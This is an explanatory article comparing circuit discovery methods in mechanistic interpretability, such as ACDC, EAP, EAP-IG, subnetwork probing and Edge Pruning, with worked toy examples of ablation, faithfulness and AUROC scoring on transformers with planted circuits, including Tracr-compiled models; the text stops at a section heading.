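# How circuit discovery methods disagree on transformers with planted circuits

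## What is a circuit, and how can a discovery method be marked right or wrong?

Circuit discovery is the search for the small part of a neural network that performs a given task. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out which algorithms a trained network runs. Researchers first traced circuits by hand, through long series of experiments on one model. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the search in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, and many other methods have followed. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library that contains thirteen methods.

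Circuit discovery methods often return different circuits for the same model and task. In an ordinary language model, it is hard to say which is right because nobody knows the true circuit. Some researchers therefore test the methods on transformers in which they have planted a circuit.

### A transformer as a graph

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers. Each layer usually contains several attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another, and one MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each position separately.

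*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how these components communicate. Each one reads from the residual stream, a running sum of the original token vectors and everything earlier components have added, and then adds its own output. A head in layer 10 can therefore read what a head in layer 2 wrote, even if no layer in between acted on it.

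This lets us draw the model as a computational graph. The nodes are the attention heads, the MLPs, the input and the output, and each node has an edge to every node later in the computation. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard et al., 2026) describes an edge in terms of weights. If component *i* writes to the stream through a matrix W_O and component *j* reads from it through a matrix W_I, the product W_I W_O determines how much of *i*'s output *j* can pick up. An attention head reads the stream in three ways. Its query and key determine which positions it attends to, and its value determines what it copies from them. Detailed graphs therefore give each head three incoming edges from every earlier node.

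The remaining definitions use a toy model with two layers. The first layer contains two attention heads, H1 and H2, and an MLP, M1. The second contains one head, H3, and an MLP, M2. Including the input and the output, the model has seven nodes, which form 21 pairs. H1 and H2 run in parallel and cannot feed each other, so there are 20 edges, counting one per remaining pair.

A circuit, in the definition that Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, is a set of nodes and edges in this graph. Which set depends on the task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied unfinished sentences of this kind: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A competent model adds "Mary". The task goes by the name of indirect object identification, or IOI. Suppose that in the toy model H1 detects which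 name occurs twice, and H3 copies the other name to the output. The circuit then has four edges:

- Input → H1, which carries the names to the head that looks for a repetition
- H1 → H3, which carries the result
- Input → H3, which carries the names to be copied
- H3 → Output, which carries the answer

The other 16 edges also carry numbers, but they make no difference to this task. The real circuit that Wang and colleagues traced in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, is much messier and involves 26 attention heads.

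### Three ways to switch off an edge

Researchers test whether an edge matters by replacing the value it carries and checking whether the output changes. This is called ablation, and the result depends on which replacement they use.

Say that H1 writes just two numbers to the stream. The first is always 5. The second is +1 if the sentence repeats the second of the two names and −1 if it repeats the first. For the sentence above, where John is the second name and comes back, H1 writes (5, +1). Now ablate the edge H1 → H3:

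| Ablation | What H3 receives from H1 | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| None | (5, +1) | the sentence itself |
| Zero | (0, 0) | nowhere |
| Mean | (5, 0) | the average over many sentences, half of each kind |
| Resample | (5, −1) | a second sentence, in which Mary gives the drink |

Zero ablation removes both the information about the names and the 5. If H3 depends on that 5, the output may break for a reason unrelated to the names. Wang and colleagues raised this objection and found that zero ablation gave noisy results in practice. They used mean ablation instead, which keeps whatever is constant across the reference sentences and removes only what varies.

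Mean ablation replaces H1's output with (5, 0), a value H1 never writes. Resample ablation, also known as an interchange intervention, avoids this problem by using a value that the component produces on another input, called the corrupted input. Conmy and colleagues preferred it because more interpretability projects had used it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation, acknowledges that stricter tests exist, and argues that using a less strict one is not so bad.

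Resampling also requires choosing a corrupted input. If the corrupted sentence has Mary giving the drink, the ablated edge pushes the model towards "John". If it contains three unrelated names, as in the reference sentences of Wang and colleagues, no name repeats and the edge pushes the model towards neither name. Mueller and colleagues say that the corrupted input largely defines the task.

Whether an edge belongs to a circuit can also depend on the type of ablation. If an edge always carries the value 5, the model might fail under zero ablation, so the edge would belong to the circuit. Mean or resample ablation would replace the 5 with another 5, which changes nothing, so the edge would be left out. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, concluded from a similar case that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until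 one also specifies the ablation. This applies to planted circuits too.

Researchers can also ablate whole nodes. Replacing the output of H1 changes what M1, H3, M2 and the output all read, whereas ablating the edge H1 → H3 changes only what H3 reads. Edge ablation is more fine-grained and is the natural choice when the answer should be a list of edges.

### Faithfulness and recovery

Ablation can also score a complete circuit: keep the circuit, ablate everything outside it, and check how much of the behaviour survives. The result is the circuit's faithfulness. Mueller and colleagues define it as

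f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m measures performance on the task, N is the full network, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the empty circuit, with everything ablated. For m they use a difference in logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next words. Suppose the full toy model scores "Mary" 3 points above "John". With every edge resampled from the sentence in which Mary gives the drink, it scores "Mary" 3 points below. A candidate circuit that puts "Mary" 2.4 points ahead has a faithfulness of (2.4 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.9. Other studies compare the model's whole distribution over next words, usually with the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another.

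Faithfulness can be measured on any model because it requires no knowledge of the true circuit. But the full network always scores a perfect 1, so a score is hard to interpret without the circuit's size. The score also depends on how the ablation is done. For the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small, the original measurement gave 87%, while Miller and colleagues got values above 100% and below 0% from other reasonable-looking settings. A higher score doesn't guarantee a better circuit, either. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equally large circuits that four discovery methods had found in ordinary language models. In 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score matched the model's answers on new prompts less often than the other circuit did.

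Recovery, a different standard, compares the discovered circuit with the true one edge by edge, so it requires a known true circuit. Conmy and colleagues used circuits that earlier researchers had traced by hand, and warned that these probably contain superfluous edges and miss important ones. The warning seems fair. Wang and colleagues report that their own circuit fails the hardest of their tests, and *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) found that some edges of a hand-traced circuit could be removed without any loss of faithfulness. When a discovered circuit differs from a hand-traced one, the error may therefore be in either.

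According to Tan and colleagues, there is no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer. A planted circuit avoids this problem, because the people who built the model know which edges they meant it to use. One way to plant a circuit is to compile it with Tracr, a tool that translates a short program directly into transformer weights. The other is to train it in with Strict Interchange Intervention Training (SIIT), which teaches a transformer to follow a given circuit and penalises any influence on the output from components outside it. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) used SIIT to make the test models of *INTERPBENCH*.

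### Marking two methods on the toy model

Once the planted circuit is on the table, discovery becomes a classification problem. Each edge is either in the circuit or not, and the method either returns it or does not. That leaves four possible outcomes: true positives (TP, planted edges that the method returns), false negatives (FN, planted edges that it misses), false positives (FP, other edges that it returns) and true negatives (TN, other edges that it leaves out). Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, list the standard measures built from these counts:

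- true positive rate, also called recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall is the share of the planted circuit that the method found. Precision is the share of the returned edges that are correct.

Suppose two methods, X and Y, search the toy model. X returns four edges: Input → H1, H1 → H3, H3 → Output and H1 → Output. The first three are right, the last is wrong, and Input → H3 is missing. Y returns all four planted edges and four wrong ones: Input → H2, H2 → H3, Input → M1 and M1 → H3.

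| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Edges returned | 4 | 8 |
| Planted edges found | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Other edges returned | 1 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Recall (true positive rate) | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| False positive rate | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.50 |

It is not obvious which result is better. X is compact but lacks the edge that brings H3 the names to copy. Y contains the whole mechanism, but half its edges are wrong. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the structural Hamming distance, which here is the number of wrong edges plus the number of missing ones. By that count, X has two errors and Y has four. Comparing only the nodes would show no errors in X, because its four edges connect the same four nodes as the planted circuit.

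These figures also depend on how strict each method is. Most methods have a setting for this, and a stricter Y would have returned fewer wrong edges. To compare methods without choosing one setting, researchers vary it over its whole range and plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The result is the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. For a method that scores every edge, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen planted edge ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Gupta and colleagues mark methods on InterpBench this way, and Mueller and colleagues do the same on a model with a planted IOI circuit.

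The toy model has 4 × 16 = 64 pairs of a planted edge and an outside edge. Suppose X ranks the planted edges 1st, 2nd, 3rd and 12th out of 20. The first three rank above all 16 outside edges, which gives 48 correctly ordered pairs. The fourth ranks above eight outside edges, which adds 8. The AUROC is 56/64, or 0.875.

Y ranks the planted edges 2nd, 4th, 5th and 7th. They rank above 15, 14, 14 and 13 outside edges respectively, which again adds up to 56. So the two methods have the same AUROC, even though Y puts all four planted edges near the top, mixed with outside edges, while the other method puts one planted edge far down its list.

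Some methods return a set of edges instead of ranking them. Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC, returns one set for each threshold. They ran it at many thresholds, plotted one point per run, and joined the points pessimistically, giving the method no credit for results between two runs.

### High AUROC, low precision

In the toy model, a fifth of the edges belong to the circuit. The share is usually far smaller in larger models, which affects how informative an AUROC is. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate, which is the fraction of planted edges a method selects, against the false positive rate, which is the fraction of other edges it selects. Having more edges outside the circuit does not in itself change either rate, but it does change precision, because precision is calculated from the selected edges of both classes.

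Saito and Rehmsmeier illustrate this with 20 items and a classifier whose true positive rate is 0.6 and whose false positive rate is 0.4. With ten positives and ten negatives, six of the ten items it labels positive are correct, so its precision is 0.6. With five positives and 15 negatives, the rates stay the same, but three of the nine items it labels positive are correct, so its precision falls to 0.33.

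In a language model, the circuit can be a much smaller share of the edges. Conmy and colleagues count about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small, and ACDC selected 68 of them for a task in which the model completes a year with a later one. Suppose the true circuit also has 68 edges, and a method ranks 1,597 wrong edges first and then all 68 right ones. Those wrong edges are only 5% of the edges outside the circuit, so the AUROC is high, at 0.95. Yet a user who wants the whole circuit has to accept 1,665 edges, of which 4% are correct, and no other cut-off gives higher precision. Random guessing would give a precision of 0.2%, so the method does better than chance, but nobody could work out the mechanism from its output.

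The effect is milder in models with planted circuits, which are smaller. The largest graph among Tan and colleagues' 16 held-out test cases has 1,520 edges. If 30 of those edges formed the circuit, the same kind of ranking, with an AUROC of 0.95, would reach a precision of about 29%.

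## How does each method decide which edges belong to the circuit?

In principle, finding a circuit is an optimisation problem. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) defines the goal as finding, among all circuits below a certain size, the one whose output stays closest to the full model's after resample ablation of all other edges. The toy model has 20 edges and therefore about a million possible circuits (2^20), so a computer could try them all. This is not feasible for GPT-2 Small, where the number of possible circuits has more than 9,600 digits.

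All the methods therefore take shortcuts. ACDC removes edges one after another and checks the output each time. The head importance score (HISP), edge attribution patching (EAP) and its variant EAP-IG use gradients to estimate the effect of each removal without carrying it out. Subnetwork probing (SP) and Edge Pruning give each node or edge a number between 0 (remove) and 1 (keep), and train all these numbers together.

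### ACDC: test every edge in turn

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output to the input. Conmy and colleagues describe these steps:

1. Run the model on the corrupted inputs and store what each component writes.
2. Start at the output node and take one of its incoming edges. Replace the value on that edge with the stored one, and run the model on the original inputs.
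3. If the output barely changes, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise, put it back.
4. Test the node's other incoming edges in the same way, then move on to the next node towards the input.

"Barely" has an exact meaning here. Let G be the full model and H whatever remains of the graph at this point. ACDC removes an edge if

KL(G ‖ H without the edge) − KL(G ‖ H) < τ,

where KL is the average KL divergence from the full model's predictions, and τ is a threshold that the user chooses.

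In the toy model, the output node has six incoming edges, and we set the threshold τ to 0.1. Removing M2 → Output changes nothing, so that edge is dropped. Removing H3 → Output turns a 3-point lead for "Mary" into a 3-point lead for "John". If these were the only two possible words, the probability of "Mary" would fall from 95% to 5%, and the KL divergence would rise from 0 to 2.7. This is far above τ, so the edge stays. The other four edges into the output are dropped.

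ACDC tests M2's five incoming edges next. M2 has no outgoing edges left, so these edges cannot affect the result, and ACDC removes them all. Of the four edges into H3, it keeps the ones from H1 and the input. M1 and H2 now have no outgoing edges either, so ACDC removes their incoming edges too, but it keeps Input → H1. After 20 tests, the four planted edges remain.

In real models, the result depends heavily on τ. On the IOI task in GPT-2 Small, a run with τ = 0.0575 returned nine attention heads, all in the hand-traced circuit. A run with τ = 0.00398 returned 443 edges, and some of the heads they connect are not in the hand-traced circuit. The threshold also limits only the increase in divergence from each removal. In the toy example, a hundred removals that each raise the divergence by 0.05 would all pass the test, yet together they would raise it by 5.

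The order of the tests also matters, because ACDC tests each edge on a graph from which it has already removed other edges. If two edges carry the same information and either one is enough, ACDC removes the one it tests first and keeps the other. Conmy and colleagues normally went from later layers to earlier ones and, within a layer, from the highest-numbered head to the lowest. For one task, in which a small model continues a repeated sequence, they got better results by starting from the lowest-numbered head. That is a little worrying, since heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily.

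The user can replace the KL divergence with another measure. For compiled models that output numbers instead of predicting words, Conmy and colleagues used the distance between the correct and the actual output. For language models, they advise against maximising the logit difference, because the search can find circuits that exceed the full model's value. Some circuits for the IOI task reached a logit difference above 15, compared with about 4 for the full model. The KL divergence penalises any departure from the full model's output, whether the circuit does better or worse on the task.

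ACDC's main drawback is its running time, because it needs a separate forward pass over the data for every edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, write that the number of passes grows exponentially with the number of nodes. This seems to be a mistake. The algorithm tests each edge once, so the number of passes grows in proportion to the number of edges, as Bhaskar and colleagues say, and roughly with the square of the number of nodes. Conmy and colleagues' run with nine heads took only eight minutes on one GPU because they did not split the heads into queries, keys and values. Larger runs sometimes took several hours.

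### HISP: score components with a gradient

A gradient measures how quickly one quantity changes when another changes slightly. In a neural network, a single backward pass, the computation also used in training, gives the gradient of the output score with respect to every activation. If those gradients predict the effects of ablations, a method can use them instead of running the ablations.

HISP, short for Head Importance Score for Pruning, comes from Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, who wanted to remove unimportant attention heads from a model. Multiply the output A_h of head h by a number ξ_h, which is normally 1. The importance of the head is the sensitivity of the loss L to this number:

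I_h = average of |∂L/∂ξ_h| = average of |A_h(x) · ∂L/∂A_h(x)|,

where the average runs over the inputs x and the dot stands for the product of two vectors. The second form follows from the chain rule. It estimates how much the loss would change if the head's output shrank to zero.

For circuit discovery, Conmy and colleagues replaced zero with the value from the corrupted input x′, and extended the score to other components C, such as MLPs:

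I_C = average of |(C(x) − C(x′)) · ∂L/∂C(x)|.

Here L can be any measure of the behaviour, such as the lead of "Mary" over "John". HISP rescales the scores within each layer, so a component can rank highly because the other components in its layer have little effect. The user then keeps the k components with the highest rescaled scores.

The method takes very little compute. The original score needs one forward and one backward pass over the data to cover all the heads, which is why *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) uses it in a case study of a model with 66 billion parameters. The version with corrupted inputs needs one more forward pass.

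However, HISP selects nodes rather than edges, so Conmy and colleagues counted every edge between two selected nodes as part of the circuit. If HISP correctly selects H1 and H3 in the toy model, adding the input and output gives six edges. Four are the planted ones, but Input → Output and H1 → Output are not, so a third of the edges are wrong even though every node is right. The problem grows with the circuit, because the number of possible edges increases much faster than the number of nodes.

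### EAP: the same estimate for every edge

Edge attribution patching applies this idea to edges. Consider an edge from a source u to a target v. On the original input it carries z_u, and on the corrupted input z′_u. The true effect of ablating the edge is the change in L when z′_u replaces z_u. Syed and colleagues approximate it with the first term of a Taylor series, which treats L as a straight line near its present value:

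change in L ≈ (z′_u − z_u) · ∂L/∂(value on the edge).

This would seem to require a separate gradient for each edge. But the target's input is just the sum of everything its incoming edges carry. Adding a little to any one of them has the same effect as adding it directly to the sum, so all the edges into v share one gradient, ∇_v L, taken at the input of v. The score becomes

score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v L.

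An edge's score is the change in the source's output times the gradient at the target's input. One forward pass on the original input and one on the corrupted input give the changes, and one backward pass gives the gradients. In the toy model, six changes and six gradients are enough to score all 20 edges.

For the edge H1 → H3, the source's output changes from (5, +1) to (5, −1), a difference of (0, −2). Suppose L is the lead of "Mary" over "John" and has gradient (0.4, 3) at H3's input. The score is 0 × 0.4 − 2 × 3 = −6, which matches the actual fall in the lead from 3 to −3. The constant 5 doesn't affect the score, just as it has no effect under resample ablation.

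EAP also avoids the cancellation that can occur in node scores. Four components read H1's output, and the gradient with respect to that output is the sum of the gradients at their inputs. If H1 raised the lead through one edge and lowered it equally through another, the two contributions would cancel in HISP, and H1 might look irrelevant. EAP would give both edges large scores, one positive and one negative.

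To turn scores into a circuit, Syed and colleagues keep the k edges with the largest absolute values. They ignore the sign because an edge that works against the right answer is still part of the mechanism. But the selected edges may not connect. If k is 2, the method could return Input → H1 and H1 → H3, with no route to the output. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, instead build the circuit backwards from the output. At each step they add the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit. This guarantees a route to the output, but not one from the input. In one of their tests, on subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges disappeared when they removed the dead ends.

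One of EAP's two assumptions is that L changes linearly between the original and the corrupted value. When it doesn't, the estimate can be badly wrong. KL divergence is an extreme case. On the original input, the unchanged model's divergence from itself is zero, which is the minimum, so the gradient and every score are also zero. Syed and colleagues therefore had to use task-specific measures such as the logit difference.

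The other assumption is that each edge has an effect of its own, whatever happens to the rest. Tan and colleagues show why this can fail when two edges enter the same component. Let d₁ and d₂ be small changes in what the two edges carry. The effect of making both changes, minus the sum of their separate effects, is approximately

d₁ᵀ Q d₂,

where Q is the matrix of second derivatives of the performance measure with respect to the component's input. Suppose the measure is the product of two numbers, each of which is 1 on the original input and 0 on the corrupted one. Ablating either edge lowers the product from 1 to 0. So does ablating both. Separately the two ablations cost 2 in total, and together they cost only 1. Individual scores cannot capture this, however accurate they are. ACDC handles such cases somewhat better, since it tests each edge with the earlier removals in place, but it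 also considers only one removal at a time.

### EAP-IG: average the gradient along the way

EAP with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG, addresses EAP's straight-line assumption. Suppose "Mary" leads by 3 points when the second number H3 receives from H1 is above 0.5, and "John" leads by 3 when it is below −0.5. In between, the lead changes by 6 points per unit. On the original input the number is +1, where small changes don't affect the lead, so the gradient is zero and EAP gives no importance to an edge that decides the answer.

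Integrated gradients, an older technique for measuring the importance of a model's inputs, averages the gradient over several points between two inputs. With five points, the number from H1 might be −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. The gradients there are 0, 6, 6, 0 and 0, which average 2.4. Multiplying by the change of −2 gives a score of −4.8, which is much closer to the true effect of −6 than a score of zero.

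Hanna and colleagues obtain the intermediate points by blending the two sentences. They take the embeddings of both, that is, the vectors that represent their tokens at the start of the model, and mix them in different proportions. If e and e′ are the original and corrupted embeddings, the score with K steps is

score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/K) Σ ∇_v L(e′ + (k/K)(e − e′)), with k running from 1 to K.

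With K = 1, the only point is the original input, and the formula reduces to EAP. Hanna and colleagues used five steps, which takes about five times as much computation as EAP, though three would have been enough on the tasks where they compared different numbers of steps. Using blended inputs also makes the KL divergence usable, because its gradient is generally not zero on them.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) also uses integrated gradients, but it keeps the sentence fixed and interpolates one component's output from its original to its corrupted value, taking the gradient at ten points along the way. The components in the study are much finer than attention heads, but the same calculation works for heads and MLPs.

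The two versions differ in what they estimate. When only one component's output moves, and it moves in a straight line, the average gradient times the total change approaches the true effect of ablating that component as the number of points grows, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Blending the embeddings does not guarantee this, because it changes every component at once, and a typical component's output does not move in a straight line as the sentence changes. So it is not too surprising that Hanna and colleagues found EAP-IG's scores no more consistently close to the true ablation effects than EAP's, even though its circuits were often more faithful.

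Marks and colleagues' version is slower because components can share a run only if neither feeds the other. In the toy model, H1 and H2 could share their runs, while the input, M1, H3 and M2 would each need their own. With ten points, that makes 50 runs, compared with five for the blended sentences. Hanna and colleagues found that the two versions gave about equally faithful circuits in GPT-2 Small. A much simpler variant, which averages only the gradients on the original and the corrupted input, did worse than EAP-IG on only one of their six tasks. They also describe a variant in Miller and colleagues' software that interpolates the outputs of all components at once. Studies that report results for "EAP-IG" may therefore have used different algorithms.

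### Subnetwork probing: train a mask

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, originally developed subnetwork probing to test whether a language model already contains information about grammar, such as which words are nouns. They searched for a subset of the model's weights that could perform a grammatical task with all the other weights set to zero. They gave each weight, or each group of weights, a mask of 1 to keep it or 0 to remove it.

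Gradient descent cannot train a mask that jumps from 0 to 1. Cao and colleagues therefore draw each mask Z at random from a distribution that covers the values in between:

U = a random number between 0 and 1

S = σ((log(U / (1 − U)) + θ) / β)

Z = min(1, max(0, 1.2 S − 0.1))

The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β controls how sharply the values gather at the two ends. The last line stretches this range slightly past both ends, then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1, so Z is often exactly 0 or 1. Training adjusts only θ. If β is 2/3, a mask with θ = 0 is 0 in 17% of draws, 1 in 17%, and in between in the rest. At θ = 3, it is 1 in 80% of draws and 0 in only 1%.

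Training minimises the error on the task plus a penalty:

task loss + λ × (average probability that a mask is not 0).

The setting λ controls the penalty for keeping a component. With d masks, each open mask adds about λ/d to the total loss. Training should remove a component that lowers the task loss by less than this, even if the model uses it. Cao and colleagues left λ at zero for the first quarter of training, then raised it gradually.

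Conmy and colleagues made three changes to turn this into a circuit discovery method. They dropped the extra classifier that Cao and colleagues had trained on top of the model. They used the KL divergence from the full model as the task loss. And they put the masks on the outputs of components instead of on weights, so that a component writes

Z × (original output) + (1 − Z) × (corrupted output).

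An open mask leaves the component unchanged, a closed mask resample-ablates it, and a partly open mask mixes the original and resampled activations. Conmy and colleagues trained masks with 32 different values of λ, from 0.01 to 250, to get circuits of different sizes.

At the end, the method rounds each mask to 0 or 1. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes this step as a simple cut-off. Rounding can change the model's behaviour. If H1's mask settles at 0.6, the second number it writes is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2. H3 may still copy the right name from this weak signal. Rounding the mask up to 1 restores the signal to +1, but a cut-off above 0.6 rounds the mask down to 0, so the signal flips to −1 and the circuit fails. The behaviour of a model with many half-open masks is therefore a poor guide to the circuit that rounding will produce.

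Node SP gives every reader of H1 the same mixture of H1's original and corrupted outputs. Like HISP, it selects nodes rather than edges, so Conmy and colleagues again had to count all the edges between the remaining nodes as part of the circuit. Edge SP puts a separate mask on each edge, so H3 can read H1's original output while the output node reads the corrupted one. Conmy and colleagues mentioned an edge version only as a possibility, but Tan and colleagues ran both. For the toy model, node SP would need five masks for the heads and MLPs, and edge SP would need 20. For GPT-2 Small, the numbers are 156 and over 32,000.

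The main advantage of training the masks together is that the training signal can reflect interactions between edges, such as when one edge matters only while another is open. But gradient descent may not find the best combination, and the penalty favours small circuits over complete ones. When two components do the same job, keeping both increases the penalty and brings little benefit, so training is likely to remove one of them.

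### Edge Pruning: masks on edges, with a target size

Edge Pruning also trains a mask for every edge, using almost the same random distribution. The input of component i becomes

sum over all earlier components j of (z_ji × y_j + (1 − z_ji) × y′_j),

where y_j and y′_j are what j writes in the original and the corrupted run, and z_ji is the mask on the edge from j to i. A single residual stream cannot hold a different mixture for each component, so Bhaskar and colleagues changed the model to store every component's output separately and add them up anew for each reader. This takes more memory.

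A user of subnetwork probing sets a price per mask and finds out afterwards how large the circuit is. In Edge Pruning, the user sets a target for the sparsity s, the fraction of edges to remove. The training loss is the KL divergence from the full model plus

λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²,

where t is the target. The training procedure also adjusts λ₁ and λ₂, but in the opposite direction: it raises them as long as the circuit is too large, so the pressure increases. In GPT-2 Small, t rises from 0 to its final value over the first 2,500 of 3,000 training steps. The result usually falls slightly short of the target, so Bhaskar and colleagues sometimes set t above 1, which would mean removing more than all of the edges, simply to push harder.

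Very small circuits were hard to reach with edge masks alone, so Bhaskar and colleagues added a mask for each node. An edge survives only if its own mask and its source node's mask are both open. Closing one node mask therefore removes every edge that leaves that node. To round the masks at the end, the method uses their average value as the fraction to keep and searches for the cut-off that keeps exactly that fraction. This cut-off is usually between 0.2 and 0.8.

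The user therefore has many settings to choose, and they do not carry over easily from one model to another. For one small compiled model, Bhaskar and colleagues used 720 training steps and an edge target of 0.92. For another, they found the strength of the sparsity term hard to set, and eventually used 6,000 steps and a target of 1.02. If a model's circuit is unknown, a user could judge such choices only by the size and faithfulness of the resulting circuit.

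The starting values and the random draws also affect which edges survive. Bhaskar and colleagues ran the method 12 times on each of three tasks in GPT-2 Small. The circuits were similar in size and faithfulness, but for most pairs of runs, only 50% to 70% of the edges found in at least one run were found in both. For two circuits of equal size, 18% to 33% of the edges in each are therefore missing from the other. If a planted circuit is the only correct answer, at least one circuit in such a pair must contain errors, even though both reproduce the behaviour about equally well.

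### The designs side by side

Bhaskar and colleagues timed three of the methods on the IOI task, using the same type of GPU and circuits of the same size. With 200 examples, EAP took 21 seconds, Edge Pruning 46 minutes and ACDC more than five hours. With 100,000 examples, ACDC was too slow to run and EAP took 3.4 hours, but Edge Pruning took only 51 minutes because its number of training steps was fixed. Edge Pruning also worked on CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million edges, although each run used 32 GPUs for about 35 hours.

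Syed and colleagues suggest combining the methods by using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest. This saves time, but ACDC cannot restore an edge that EAP has wrongly discarded.

The methods that work on edges should largely agree if each edge's effect is proportional to the change in its value and independent of all other edges. When effects level off or depend on each other, the differences in the table below start to affect which edges each method selects.

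| Method | Selects | Type of evidence | How it judges them | Main setting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | edges | ablation | one at a time, after earlier removals | threshold τ | one forward pass per edge |
| HISP | nodes | gradient | each separately | number kept, k | two forward passes, one backward |
| EAP | edges | gradient | each separately | number kept, k | two forward passes, one backward |
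| EAP-IG | edges | average of several gradients | each separately | number kept, k, and number of steps, K | about K times EAP |
| Node SP | nodes | partial ablation, trained by gradient descent | all together | penalty λ | one training run per λ |
| Edge SP | edges | partial ablation, trained by gradient descent | all together | penalty λ | one training run per λ |
| Edge Pruning | edges | partial ablation, trained by gradient descent | all together | target sparsity t | one training run per target |

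## What do the methods find in models compiled by Tracr?

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer without any training, so the model's circuit is known in advance. Researchers have since run circuit discovery methods on two of these compiled models. The results range from perfect recovery to an AUROC of 0.193, and most of the spread comes from the choice of ablation.

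### From a program to weights

Tracr's programs are in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language). Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed this language so that each instruction matches something a transformer can do. A RASP variable is a sequence with one value per token. Two variables are built in: `tokens`, which is the input itself, and `indices`, which holds the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on. A program makes new variables from these in two main ways:

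- An elementwise operation works on each position separately. For example, 3 × `indices` gives 0, 3, 6 and so on. This is a job for an MLP.
- A select-aggregate pair moves information between positions. `select` decides which positions each position reads, and `aggregate` averages a variable over them. This is a job for an attention head.

If S_ij is 1 when position i reads position j and 0 otherwise, the average of a variable v is

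aggregate(S, v)_i = Σ_j S_ij v_j / Σ_j S_ij.

Lindner and colleagues' main example has three lines:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks every "x" with a 1. The second lets each position read itself and everything before it. The third averages the marks, which gives the fraction of "x" tokens so far. For the input "x a c x", this works out as follows:

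| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of positions read | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Lindner and colleagues describe six steps from this program to a working model:

1. Tracr draws the program as a graph, in which `is_x` depends on `tokens`, and `frac_prevs` depends on `is_x` and `indices`.
2. It lists the values that each variable can take. The lists are finite because the vocabulary and the maximum length are fixed.
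3. It translates each operation separately. `is_x` becomes an MLP, and the select-aggregate pair becomes an attention head.
4. It assigns these parts to layers. Attention comes before the MLP in every layer, so `is_x` goes into the MLP of layer 1 and the head has to wait for layer 2. The head in layer 1 and the MLP in layer 2 are left with nothing to do.
5. It reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable. This model has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input (tokens, positions and a constant 1), one holds `is_x` and one holds `frac_prevs`.
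6. It writes out the weight matrices.

A softmax never gives an attention weight of exactly zero, so Tracr multiplies the head's attention scores by 100 before the softmax. The selected positions then share the attention almost equally, and the others get practically nothing. Tracr also puts a special token at the start of every input, which a head can attend to when the program selects no position.

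If we treat each head as one node, the planted circuit has four edges:

- Input → first MLP, which carries the tokens
- First MLP → second head, which carries `is_x`
- Input → second head, which carries the positions
- Second head → Output, which carries the fraction

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* calls this task tracr-xproportion and gives its circuit 10 edges. The number is higher partly because the graph splits each head into query, key and value.

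The other test program, tracr-reverse, reverses a list, so that [0, 3, 2, 1] becomes [1, 2, 3, 0]. Each position i has to read position (length − i − 1). The compiled model has three layers, and most of its computation determines which position to read. Only the last head moves tokens. The model's circuit has 15 edges.

### A larger supply of programs

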